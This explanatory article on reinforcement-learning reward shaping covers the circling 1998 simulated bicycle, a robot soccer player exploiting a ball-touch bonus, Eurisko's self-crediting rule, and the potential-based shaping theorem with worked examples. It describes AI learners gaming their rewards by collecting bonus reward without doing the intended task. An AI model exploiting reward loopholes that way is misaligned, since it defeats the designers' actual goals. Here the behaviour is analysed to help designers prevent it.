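It would be easier to test whether a rule could gain credit this way than to confirm that one did. Someone could add a self-crediting rule to the recovered program by hand, see whether the rule's Worth rises towards 1000, and search the source for code that the rules cannot modify. If the added rule gained nothing, they would need to find out whether Lenat's protection was already in place or whether this version of Eurisko never rewarded rules in the way needed for his story to be true.

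## The simulated bicycle that circled instead of riding to its goal

Eurisko's self-crediting rule raised its own rating by writing to a record. The 1998 bicycle learner could not edit its reward, because a simulator computed it and the learner could only steer and lean. It rode in circles because the simulator rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away.

### The bicycle and its controls

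The learner came from the Niels Bohr Institute, a physics institute in Copenhagen, where Jette Randløv was a doctoral student in Preben Alstrøm's group. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), described the balancing half of the work for Danish readers. At each time step, the learner received five numbers: the angle of the handlebars, how fast they were turning, how far the bicycle was leaning, how fast the lean was changing, and how fast that rate was changing. It then chose a torque to apply to the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight to one side. Randløv included the second control because cyclists at speed often turn by leaning slightly into the bend without turning the handlebars. Each control had three settings, which gave nine possible actions.

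The learner could not pedal or brake. Randløv's follow-up on the same task, *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, reports a distance of 2.8 km in 1,000 seconds, or about 10 km/h. The reward was −1 when the bicycle fell and 0 at every other step.

Randløv made the front fork vertical to simplify the equations, although this made the task harder. On an ordinary bicycle the fork slopes, and the front tyre touches the ground a little behind the steering axis. This offset, called trail, helps the wheel turn into a lean, but the simulated bicycle had none.

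*The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* (Martin, 2003) applies a different learning method to the same task and describes the simulation in more detail. The bicycle counts as fallen when it leans more than 12 degrees. At each 0.01-second step, a small random number alters the rider's position, so the same action does not always have the same result. A rider who does nothing falls after an average of 1.74 seconds, or about 5 metres.

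In the full task, the learner also had to reach a goal 1,000 metres away.

### How Sarsa(λ) learns from a fall

The learner used Sarsa(λ), which estimates the return, Q(s, a), from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The name comes from the five elements of each update: state, action, reward, next state and next action. Randløv's follow-up stored the estimates in a table, which meant sorting the continuous readings into a limited number of intervals.

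A fall raises the credit assignment problem. In Randløv's example, the learner turns the handlebars a little one way, a little the other way and back again, and then the bicycle falls. Sarsa(λ) divides the blame with eligibility traces, numbers that record how recently the learner used each pairing of state and action. Randløv, Barto and Rosenstein (2000), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning with a Local Control Algorithm*, set out the procedure in a few equations, which amount to four steps:

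1. Take action a in state s. Observe the reward r and the new state s′, and choose the next action a′.
2. Compute the error δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). This is how much better or worse things turned out than the old estimate predicted.
3. Set the trace of the pair (s, a) to 1, and multiply every other trace by γλ.
4. Change every estimate by α × δ × its trace, where α is a step size between 0 and 1.

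The parameter λ, also between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the traces fade. Randløv's follow-up used α = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so a trace shrinks by about 6% per step and halves in about 11 steps. Suppose that all the estimates are still 0 when the bicycle falls for the first time. The error is −1, and if the learner has used each pair only once, the estimates change as follows:

| Steps before the last action | Trace | Change in estimate |
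|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.94 | −0.47 |
| 10 | 0.54 | −0.27 |
| 50 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

With λ = 0, only the last action would have received any blame. Each further fall through the same states would have moved the blame back one step, so it would have taken about fifty more falls to reach an action fifty steps before the end. Traces spread the blame over earlier actions after a single fall, but only by recency, so an action that nearly saved the bicycle gets more blame than the earlier one that unbalanced it. As with the matchboxes of MENACE, these errors average out only over many trials.

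The balancing reward has the useful side effect of encouraging exploration. It is never positive, so if the estimates start at 0, they can only stay there or decrease. An action that the learner has not yet tried in some state therefore looks at least as good as any that has led to a fall, and the learner eventually tries it.

### Learning to balance

In the first 151 trials of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. It lasted about two and a half seconds, hardly better than a rider who does nothing. Later in the run, the learner could stay up for 30 to 40 metres. Training stopped when it stayed up for 1,000 seconds.

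Averaged over 40 learners, this took about 500 falls, according to Randløv's Danish article. Martin gives a much higher figure for the 1998 work, 1,700 trials to ride stably. The higher number may come from the full task, in which the learner also had to reach a goal. The settings also changed between publications. In the Danish article, a trace grows each time the learner repeats a choice, whereas the follow-up resets it to 1. With the follow-up's values of γ and λ, a growing trace could reach almost 17 if the learner stayed in one interval and kept choosing the same action, so the two versions can behave quite differently.

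One of the article's pictures maps every ride in a run from above and covers about three-quarters of a kilometre from top to bottom. The final ride alone was 2.8 km long, so unless the picture was nearly four times as wide as it was high, the bicycle must have been riding in curves. At this stage there was no goal and no reward for going anywhere.

### Shaping before 1999

Being able to balance gives a learner no incentive to ride to a particular place. A reward for arriving would have helped little at first, because the goal was six minutes away, or about 36,000 steps of 0.01 seconds. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward that far off is discounted to less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰ of its value.

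Randløv and Alstrøm turned to shaping. Skinner had found that he could get a rat to press a lever by rewarding any movement towards it. He wrote about this method of successive approximation in 1938, but according to *A Day of Great Illumination*, an article on the history of the idea, he first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. He coined the term "shaping" afterwards.

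In Skinner's method, the trainer demands more as the animal improves. Once a rat has learned to approach the lever, it no longer gets food just for approaching, so it cannot keep getting food by walking back and forth. No trainer adjusts a reward formula during learning, so if it rewards approaching the goal in the first trial, it still does so in the ten-thousandth.

Reinforcement learning researchers had already adapted shaping in several ways. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, traces the connection between shaping and reward functions to *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994), in which Mataric treated shaping as designing a richer reward. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used shaping to turn an expert's instructions into rewards for a real robot. Randløv and Alstrøm agreed with Mataric that such rewards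 need great care, and gave their own first attempt as an example of what can go wrong.

They also tried to separate the two halves of the task. Weyrer and colleagues (2024) note in *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* that the 1998 learner had two networks, one for balancing and one for getting to the goal. This makes sense because, as Randløv remarked in a follow-up, when a bicycle is about to fall, its position relative to the goal does not matter and may distract the learner.

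### The circles

In the first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They observed that circling earned reward, and that riding a bicycle in circles of a certain size is physically very stable.

The story soon changed a little. In the paper that introduced the theory of potential-based shaping a year later, Ng, Harada and Russell wrote that the bicycle rode in "tiny circles" near the start. A circle 40 to 100 metres across is small compared with the distance to the goal, but it is as large as a running track or a good part of one. Really tiny circles would hardly have been possible. At 2.8 metres per second, a bicycle on a circle with a 30-metre radius has to lean by about 1.5 degrees. On a circle of less than about 4 metres, it would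 have to lean by more than 12 degrees, which the simulator counts as a fall. (The rider's shifts of weight change these figures slightly.)

Suppose the reward is one point for every metre the bicycle gets closer to the goal. If the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the nearest point of the circle is 60 metres closer to the goal than the farthest point. In each lap, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres farther away. It earns 60 points per lap if the reward counts only the gains, but none if the reward also subtracts the losses.

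| Ride | Distance ridden | Points, gains only | Points, gains minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lap | 188 m | 60 | 0 |
| 17 laps | 3,204 m | 1,020 | 0 |
| Straight to the goal | 1,000 m | 1,000 | 1,000 |

After 17 laps, or about 19 minutes, the circling bicycle has collected more reward than it could have on the way to the goal, and it can keep collecting more. The circle is a reward cycle, a sequence of states that returns to its start and yields a positive total reward each time.

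Doubling the circle's radius doubles both the reward per lap and the length of the lap, so the bicycle earns 1/π, or about 0.32 points, per metre ridden on a circle of any size. The reward therefore did not favour 30 metres over 5 or 500, and the size probably depended on what was easy to ride.

### Whether circling was the best the learner could do

The usual explanation, that circling earned more reward than riding to the goal, is doubtful for the learner that Randløv and Alstrøm built. It would be true if the rider had unlimited time and future rewards counted in full.

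Riding straight at the goal earns 1 point per metre, about three times as much as circling. Circling earns more in total only because the straight ride ends after six minutes. That matters only if the learner gives weight to rewards many minutes away. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.01 seconds, a reward one second away counts for about 37% of its value and a reward ten seconds away for about 0.004%. Circling would have had the higher return only with a γ above about 0.99999, even ignoring any reward for arriving. The value of 0.99 comes from Randløv's balancing experiments and the step length from Martin's simulator. The circling runs may have used somewhat different values, but only very different ones would reverse the comparison.

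A better explanation is that the reward gave a short-sighted learner almost no guidance on where to steer. When the bicycle is heading away from the goal on a 30-metre circle, it is up to half a lap, or 34 seconds, from the next reward it can earn. For most of that time, no steering choice earns a reward within the next few seconds. The choices differ only in the risk of falling, so the learner does whatever keeps the bicycle upright.

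The incentive to straighten up is also weak on the other side of the circle, where the bicycle points straight at the goal. If it keeps to its curve, it turns by only about 5 degrees in the next second and loses less than half a per cent of the reward it would have had by going straight. A perfect learner would still straighten up, but one with coarse estimates and a penalty for falling may have difficulty leaving a stable curve that still brings in some reward.

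On this account, the bicycle case is partly reward exploitation and partly poor learning. Circling earned reward without bringing the bicycle to its goal, and there was no penalty that would have turned it around. But the learner had probably not found the best policy even for that reward. This also explains why Randløv and Alstrøm mentioned physical stability alongside the reward.

Harutyunyan and colleagues built a simpler version in which repeating a loop does earn more than going to the goal. Their learner moves around a 20-by-20 grid from the top left corner to a goal at the bottom right. It earns 1 point for each move right or down and loses nothing for moving left or up. With γ = 0.99, a direct route of 40 moves has a return of about 33, plus whatever the goal is worth. Alternating between right and left forever earns a point every second move, for a return of about 50. The learner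 therefore earns more by never reaching the goal, unless the goal is worth more than about 25 points.

The experiment consisted of 50 runs of 100 episodes each, with a limit of 10,000 steps per episode. As expected with exploitation, the learner given the extra reward got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it was finding the reward cycle. A learner given the same advice in a form that cannot create reward cycles learned faster than one given no advice.

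The same group found that a one-sided bonus did much less harm when the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The goal in that task is to keep going as long as possible, so a cycle can be a good solution. The bicycle's circles would also have been fine if Randløv and Alstrøm had wanted it only to stay up.

### The repair and what it achieved

The obvious fix is to penalize riding away from the goal. This would help both short-sighted and far-sighted learners, because a bicycle heading away from the goal would lose less reward as soon as it started to turn back. In the table above, subtracting the penalties brings the total for each lap to exactly zero. With discounting, the gains and penalties no longer cancel exactly, because later penalties count for less than earlier gains. Potential-based shaping, a form of extra reward that leaves the best behaviour unchanged, corrects for this.

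Randløv and Alstrøm instead settled on a reward based on the angle between the bicycle's heading and the direction of the goal. The reward was highest when the bicycle pointed straight at the goal, fell with the square of the angle, and became negative when the bicycle pointed well away from it.

A reward of this kind can still encourage circling. It can be written as c − ψ², where ψ is the angle in radians and c is a constant. Over one lap of a circle far from the goal, the bicycle points in every direction equally often, so the average of ψ² is π²/3, or about 3.29. If c is greater than 3.29, the total reward for a lap is positive, even though the reward is negative at the worst headings. If c is smaller, the total is negative. The designer therefore has to check the total over the whole loop, not just whether riding away from the goal is penalized.

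Martin's own reward had no positive constant. It subtracted the square of the angle to the goal and ten times the square of the lean, so a lap always cost something and the best possible score was zero. His method looked only about a second and a half ahead, but the bicycle rode directly to the goal. A learner does not need to foresee its arrival if the reward makes the right direction better at every moment. (A reward that is always negative has a danger of its own, as a learner that looks further ahead may find it cheaper to fall at once than to keep riding. A large enough penalty for falling prevents this.)

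With the repaired reward, the 1998 learner did reach the goal, but Martin reports that it took 4,200 trials to get there for the first time. Even then, it tended to ride in circles that drifted towards the goal, and it covered about 7 km to reach a point 1 km away. If those circles also had a radius of about 30 metres, it rode about 37 laps, each ending about 27 metres nearer the goal than the last. The circling continued after the reward was changed, which is further evidence that the missing penalty was not its only cause.

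Two years later, Randløv met a similar problem in work with Barto and Rosenstein. A learner had to swing a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end, up to a region from which a hand-designed controller could balance it. The designers knew this region only roughly, and in parts of it the controller would fail. If they had rewarded the learner just for entering the region, it would have earned points even where the controller was bound to fail. They therefore gave 1 point for entering and took away 2 if the learner had to take over again, so going in and out lost 1 point overall. At first, the learner entered the bad parts of the region more and more often as it learned to reach the region at all, but it later learned to avoid them.

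### Later bicycle learners

Some later work made the 1998 learner faster without changing what it was rewarded for. Randløv's follow-up added a second set of estimates that encouraged the learner to repeat action sequences that had worked before, which roughly halved the time it took to learn to balance. In *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (2000), Randløv helped the learner by starting it on an easier physical problem. A designer can do this without adding a reward for progress, and so without creating a new reward cycle.

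Martin's results suggest that much of the difficulty came from how the learner represented what it had learned. His policies were simple weighted sums of the lean, the handlebar angle, how fast each was changing, and the angle to the goal. When he set the weights at random, 0.30% of the policies consistently reached the goal, and more than half of those took a path within 1% of the length of the shortest path reported. Including the acceleration of the lean raised the share that reached the goal to 0.55%. Random search could therefore be expected to find a nearly optimal policy within a few hundred tries, compared with thousands of trials for the 1998 learner. With Martin's own learning method, the bicycle fell 40 to 60 times before it rode stably, and after one stable ride it went consistently to the goal.

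This comparison is a little unfair to the earlier work, because a weighted sum suits the bicycle very well and a table of estimates can represent many policies that a weighted sum cannot. But it does show that riding the simulated bicycle straight to the goal was possible with its two controls and not inherently hard.

More recent learners work with more realistic bicycles. Weyrer and colleagues trained one to follow a path while keeping a bicycle upright by steering alone, without shifting the rider's weight. They started it on easier versions of the task and increased the difficulty as it improved. Some of the paths were full circles, so circling was part of the assigned task. Weyrer and colleagues also note that some learners since 1998 had succeeded without shaping.

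Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built CycleRL, a system that trains a deep neural network in a detailed simulator and then uses it to control a physical bicycle. Its reward combines separate terms for keeping balance, holding a given speed and steering, so the designers still had to decide how to weight them.

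## Potential-based shaping: extra reward that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

With discounting, the bicycle can still gain a small net reward on some laps despite a penalty for riding away from the goal. It is hard to tell from a reward formula whether some long sequence of actions can accumulate more reward from such gains than the real task offers. A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that extra rewards of one simple form never change which policies are best in any task, and that any other form changes them in at least some tasks.

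They traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that did not fit the formula. Two examples were the circling bicycle and a robot soccer player that David Andre and Astro Teller had rewarded for touching the ball.

### The soccer player that kept touching the ball

A team needs the ball to score, so a designer might give players a bonus for touching it. *Shaping*, a set of university lecture slides (Parr, 2024), describes how a player given this bonus "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly without trying to score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a goal is worth 1, each touch earns 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A player that touches the ball every second step forever has a return of about 5, so if a goal ended the game, scoring would earn it less than continuing to touch the ball.

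The story of the vibrating soccer player is less well documented than the bicycle's circles, which Randløv and Alstrøm reported themselves. Andre and Teller's *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999) describes a simulated soccer team they built for the 1998 RoboCup competition, but does not mention a player that vibrated. They used genetic programming, which breeds programs by recombining and altering the better ones in a population. This method needed a score for a whole game, and the score did include credit for getting near the ball and kicking it.

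Andre and Teller kept this credit very small. Getting near the ball counted in thousandths of a point and kicking it in hundredths, while goals counted in whole points and a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. Each item in the list outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Once a team could score goals, they wrote, the other items had no appreciable effect. The hints helped early teams that could not yet score, and no amount of kicking could make up for a goal. (The final team won one match, drew one and lost one, and 17 teams placed above it.)

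This works when a program scores whole games, because it can cap the total credit for kicking. A reinforcement learner receives its rewards one step at a time, with no such cap, and shrinking the bonus makes it less useful as a hint. Ng, Harada and Russell's solution allows large bonuses but later subtracts them from the learner's reward.

### The formula

The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. It should be high in states that look promising. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives the base reward plus

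F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If we ignore γ, the potential works like height on a hillside. A step uphill adds as much reward as the same step downhill takes away, so a walk that ends where it began adds nothing overall, whatever the route. Parr's intuition for the theorem is that the shaping reward around any cycle should add up to zero. Preventing positive totals would not be enough, because some tasks, such as patrolling a building, are best done by going round in a cycle, and a negative total could lead the learner to avoid that cycle.

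With discounting, the same cancellation happens along the whole of the learner's course. Suppose it passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted shaping reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, as do the two terms with Φ(s₂), leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After n steps, the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum because only the two end terms remain. If γ is less than 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term approaches zero as n grows, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀).

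So the total shaping reward depends only on where the learner starts. It is the same whether a policy heads for the goal, circles or stands still, so adding it cannot change which policy has the highest return.

According to Parr, people sometimes leave the γ out of the formula. The shaping reward is then Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the correct formula plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). This extra term rewards the agent for being in states with a high potential, and it does not cancel out. The term is small when γ is close to 1, but the shaping reward no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

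In a task that never ends, adding the same amount c to every reward is potential-based shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is not potential-based shaping, but as Ng, Harada and Russell note, it also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, because it scales every return equally.

### A worked example

For example, a task might have three states, 2, 1 and 0 steps from the goal. Reaching the goal earns a base reward of 3 and ends the task, and every other base reward is 0. The learner starts two steps away, and γ is 0.9. We can compare two courses, going straight to the goal and moving back and forth forever between the other two states.

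Under the base reward, reaching the goal is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, because the reward arrives on the second step, while shuttling earns nothing.

Now add a bonus of 1 for every step closer and charge nothing for steps back. The shuttling learner earns 1 on every second step:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

Going to the goal earns 1 on the first step and 1 + 3 on the second, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Shuttling is now better, at about 5.26. An agent that has learned this will walk up to distance 1 and turn back, because from there continuing to the goal is worth 4 and turning back is worth 0.9 × 5.26, or about 4.74.

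For the potential-based version, let Φ be minus the distance, so that the three states have potentials of −2, −1 and 0.

| Step | Simple bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 1 | 1 | 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1 |
| From 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.8 |
| From 1 to 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1.0 |

Going to the goal earns 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 2.0 in shaping reward. One round trip of the shuttle earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, and repeating it forever earns 0.38/(1 − 0.81) = 2.0. Both totals equal −Φ(2) because the sum of the shaping rewards telescopes.

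| Course | Base reward | With simple bonus | With potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttling | 0 | 5.26 | 2.0 |
| Going to the goal | 2.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The goal is ahead by 2.7 again, exactly as it was without shaping.

The formula guarantees that the learner cannot raise its return by making a round trip, even though the trip earns 0.38 in shaping reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward under this formula. A learner at distance 2 has 2.0 in shaping reward still to come. If it makes a round trip first, it earns 0.38 on the way, but the 2.0 then arrives two steps later and is worth only 0.81 × 2.0 = 1.62, so the total is still 2.0. Standing still gives the same total, because each step at distance 2 earns 0.2, and 0.2 per step forever is also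 worth 2.0.

### Why the best policy stays the best

The telescoping sum contains the main idea of the proof. Ng, Harada and Russell prove the result using Q*(s, a), the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. Their proof also covers tasks where an action's outcome is uncertain, and it shows exactly how shaping changes the values a learner estimates.

Q* satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of an action is the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the value of the best action after that:

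Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)].

Here R is the base reward, E is the average over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and take it away again inside the maximum. This changes nothing, because Φ(s′) does not depend on a′:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

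The shaping reward F has now appeared next to R. If Q̂(s, a) stands for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)].

This is the Bellman equation for the task with shaping. When γ is less than 1, it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the true values in the shaped task. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action with the highest value stays the same.

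In the worked example, going on from distance 1 is worth 3 in base reward, and turning back is worth 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43. Shaping raises both values by 1, to 4 and 3.43, because the potential at distance 1 is −1. The gap between them is still 0.57.

The same relation holds for any policy. If a policy's return in the shaped task is within 0.1 of the best possible, its return in the original task is also within 0.1 of the best possible there. This matters because learners rarely find a perfect policy.

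The proof does not depend on what Φ means. Even a potential that is highest in the worst states would leave the best policy unchanged, though it would lead the learner in the wrong direction at first.

A task with no discounting must also have a final state that the learner cannot leave and where it earns nothing more, and every policy must eventually reach that state. Otherwise, a return could be infinite, and comparing policies by their returns might make no sense.

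### Why no other formula is safe in every task

The second half of the theorem covers shaping rewards that cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ. As restated in *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, for every such reward there are transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each next state) and a base reward for which no policy that is best with shaping is also best without it.

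The proof consists of building such a task. The version here is a reconstruction and may differ in detail from the 1999 paper's.

Suppose first that the shaping reward depends on the action. In some state, it is larger by Δ for pressing a left button than for pressing a right one, even when both lead to the same next state. Consider a task in which both buttons always lead to that next state, and the base reward is Δ/2 for the right button and zero for the left. The right button is better in the original task, but shaping makes the left button better by Δ/2.

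Now suppose that the shaping reward depends only on the two states. Let E be a final state, after which the learner receives no more reward of any kind, so its potential has to be 0. If the shaping reward were potential-based, a step from any state s straight to E would earn −Φ(s). This leaves only one candidate for the potential, Φ(s) = −F(s, E). Since the reward is not potential-based, the candidate must fail for some pair of states s₁ and s₂, which means that

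F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, E) ≠ F(s₁, E).

The left side is the shaping reward for going from s₁ to E through s₂, and the right side is the shaping reward for going directly, so two routes with the same start and end earn different shaping rewards. We can build a task that offers only these two routes and adds a base reward, equal to half the difference between the two shaping rewards, to the first step of the route that gets less shaping reward. That route is better in the original task but becomes worse when shaping is added.

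The simple bonus of 1 for each step closer can change the best behaviour even without a cycle. Suppose a learner two steps from the goal can either jump straight there or take two single steps. The jump earns a bonus of 1, and the two steps earn 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If the base reward is 0.45 for jumping and 0 for walking, the learner should jump. But the bonus makes jumping worth 1.45 and walking worth 1.9.

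The second half of the theorem means only that any shaping reward that isn't potential-based will change the best behaviour in some task, which need not be the designer's. Bahrpeyma points out that people sometimes read it too strongly, as if every useful shaping reward had to be potential-based. In the worked example, the simple bonus makes shuttling attractive when the goal is worth 3. If the goal were worth 4, going there would return 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, more than the 5.26 from shuttling, and the same bonus would do no harm.

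A designer who knows the transition probabilities can use a wider range of shaping rewards. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that, for fixed transitions, a shaping reward is safe for every possible base reward if and only if all policies are equally good under the shaping reward alone. For example, suppose the learner has to pass through a coin toss that it cannot influence, and both outcomes lead to the same state. A reward of +1 for heads and −1 for tails does not fit the potential-based formula, but every policy gets the same expected amount from it.

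With the formula, the designer does not have to check whether the extra reward creates an unexpected cycle or shortcut. Those are hardest to rule out when nobody has worked out what every sequence of actions leads to, which is also when reinforcement learning is most useful.

### Testing the bicycle's rewards

If two endless trajectories from the same state have different totals of shaping reward, the reward is not potential-based, because a potential-based reward would telescope to the same total for both.

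Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward is not potential-based, because the bicycle gains reward for turning towards the goal but loses none for turning away. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem therefore does not guarantee that riding to the goal is still the best policy, and for a sufficiently far-sighted learner it is not.

The final reward, which depended on the angle ψ between the bicycle's heading and the direction of the goal, is not potential-based either. In the form c − ψ², it gives c at every step to a bicycle heading straight for the goal and c − π², or about c − 9.87, to one heading directly away from it. With γ = 0.99, the discounted totals over a long ride are about 100c and 100c − 987. These differ for every value of c, so no choice of constant makes the reward potential-based.

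This reward could have created a new loophole. A bicycle that circles the goal always has the goal at a right angle to its heading, where ψ² is about 2.47. If c is larger than that, the bicycle earns a positive reward at every step while circling. Whether circling would earn more than reaching the goal depends on the reward for reaching it and on whether the ride ends there. The 1998 learner did reach its goal, despite any such loophole.

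The obvious potential-based alternative is Φ = −distance, in metres. It would have prevented the bicycle from gaining extra reward through either kind of circling, but it might not have gotten the bicycle to the goal. If γ was 0.99, a base reward for arriving was worth almost nothing at the start, so a bicycle that stayed upright would have done almost equally well riding in any direction. Potential-based shaping preserves the original task's best policy, but it would also have left these directions almost equally good.

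At 1,000 metres from the goal, one step covers about 0.028 metres. A step towards the goal earns 1,000 − 0.99 × 999.972, or about 10.03 points, and a step away still earns about 9.97. Over a long ride, the rewards add up to 1,000 in either direction. The difference of 0.06 per step could guide a learner that had not yet estimated its future rewards. Once its estimates were accurate, they would cancel that difference almost exactly.

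For the theorem to be useful here, the designer would first have to make the reward for reaching the goal large enough, after discounting, to affect the learner's behaviour. With γ = 0.99999, a reward six minutes away keeps about 70% of its value. At around that discount factor, the one-sided reward also starts to make endless circling better than riding to the goal, so potential-based shaping offers the most protection for far-sighted learners.

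Randløv and Alstrøm's angle reward instead changed the task, in effect, to one that a short-sighted learner could solve. The theorem cannot justify such a change, because it assumes that the base reward defines what the designer wants. The change was reasonable for the bicycle task, but Randløv and Alstrøm had to find out by experiment whether it worked.

In Parr's version of the bicycle story, a bonus for balancing outweighs the reward for reaching the goal, and the bicycle circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. Shaping could plausibly fail this way, but Randløv and Alstrøm blamed a reward for riding towards the goal.

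### Testing the soccer player's reward

The bonus for touching the ball also fails the test, because a player that taps the ball forever collects more reward than one that stays away from it. A potential-based version could set the potential to 0.1 when the player is touching the ball and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, making contact then adds 0.099 to the reward. Breaking contact on the next step subtracts 0.1, which is 0.099 when discounted to the time of the touch, so each tap adds zero in total.

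This removes the incentive to vibrate but introduces a smaller problem. A shot at goal also breaks contact, so the player loses 0.1 when it shoots. The best policy is still to shoot when that is the best way to score, but a learner that has never scored has experienced only the immediate loss. Making the potential also depend on the ball's distance from the opponents' goal would help, because a good shot would then earn some reward immediately.

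### Choosing a potential

Since no potential changes the best behaviour, the designer can choose one just for how much it speeds up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell suggest approximating V*(s), the highest expected return available from state s. If Φ equals V*, the best expected return in the shaped task is 0 from every state. The best action in each state then earns an average of 0 at the next step and every worse action earns less, so the learner can choose the best action without looking further ahead.

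Parr makes the same point with value iteration, a method that repeatedly recalculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. With V* as the potential and all values starting at zero, the method finishes after one round. A designer who knew V* would already know the best policy and have no need for learning, so designers hope that a rough guess at V* will bring some of the benefit.

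Ng, Harada and Russell tried this on a square grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The learner could try to move in any of four directions. Each attempt succeeded with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise sent the learner in a random direction. Every step cost 1, and there was no discounting. (Because of the random moves, every policy reaches the goal eventually, so the grid meets the conditions for undiscounted tasks.)

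Their potential came from a short calculation. A learner that keeps trying to move towards the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step on average, so the number of steps it needs is about the distance divided by 0.8. As each step costs 1, the estimate of V* is

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8,

where the distance is the number of squares across plus the number of squares up or down. On a grid of 10 by 10, for example, the start is 18 squares from the goal and has a potential of −22.5.

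Without shaping, every step earns −1, whichever way the learner goes. With Φ₀, the learner earns an extra 1.25 for each square it moves closer to the goal and loses a further 1.25 for each square it moves away. Away from the edges of the grid, an attempt to move towards the goal therefore earns 0 on average, and an attempt to move away earns −2. The learner can tell the two apart after a few tries, long before it reaches the goal.

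They also tested half of this potential, 0.5Φ₀. The averages are then −0.5 for trying to move closer and −1.5 for trying to move away, so the hint still favours moving closer but is half as strong. This check is useful because a designer will often get the direction of progress right but misjudge the amount.

The other experiment used subgoals. The learner had to visit four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal, which made five stages. If t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the final goal and n is the number of flags collected so far, the potential is

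Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5.

This assumes that the stages are equally long and that the learner is, on average, halfway through the current one. The potential starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag, so the learner receives a bonus of 0.2t for each flag it collects (8 if t is 40) and nothing for moving between flags. A second potential, Φ₁, used a more finely tuned estimate of the remaining steps.

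A designer might have tried a bonus for collecting flags even without the theory. The bonus is safe here because the state records which flags the learner has collected, so each flag raises the potential only once. If the learner instead received 8 points every time it stepped on a flag's square, it could keep earning points by walking back and forth over the first flag, like the soccer player tapping the ball.

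Ng, Harada and Russell report that distance-based and subgoal-based potentials can substantially reduce learning time. Their grids were favourable cases, however, because there were no walls to make distance to the goal a poor guide to the number of steps needed, and the calculation of Φ₀ used the exact probability that a move would succeed. In a maze, the same potential could lead the learner into a dead end near the goal and keep it there for a while. Parr notes that a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration in this way, though the best policy remains the same.

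Potentials can also describe things other than distance or subgoals. Parr's example is a pole balanced on a moving cart, where the only base reward is a penalty for crashing. If the potential is minus the angle between the pole and the vertical, the learner loses reward as soon as the pole tips, so it can learn that tipping is bad without waiting for a crash.

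## Where the guarantee of potential-based shaping stops

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the base reward. If the base reward has a loophole, shaping leaves it in place, and a good potential may even help the learner find it sooner. A chess program that earns points for captures may still learn to choose a long loss over a quick win, whatever potential the designer adds.

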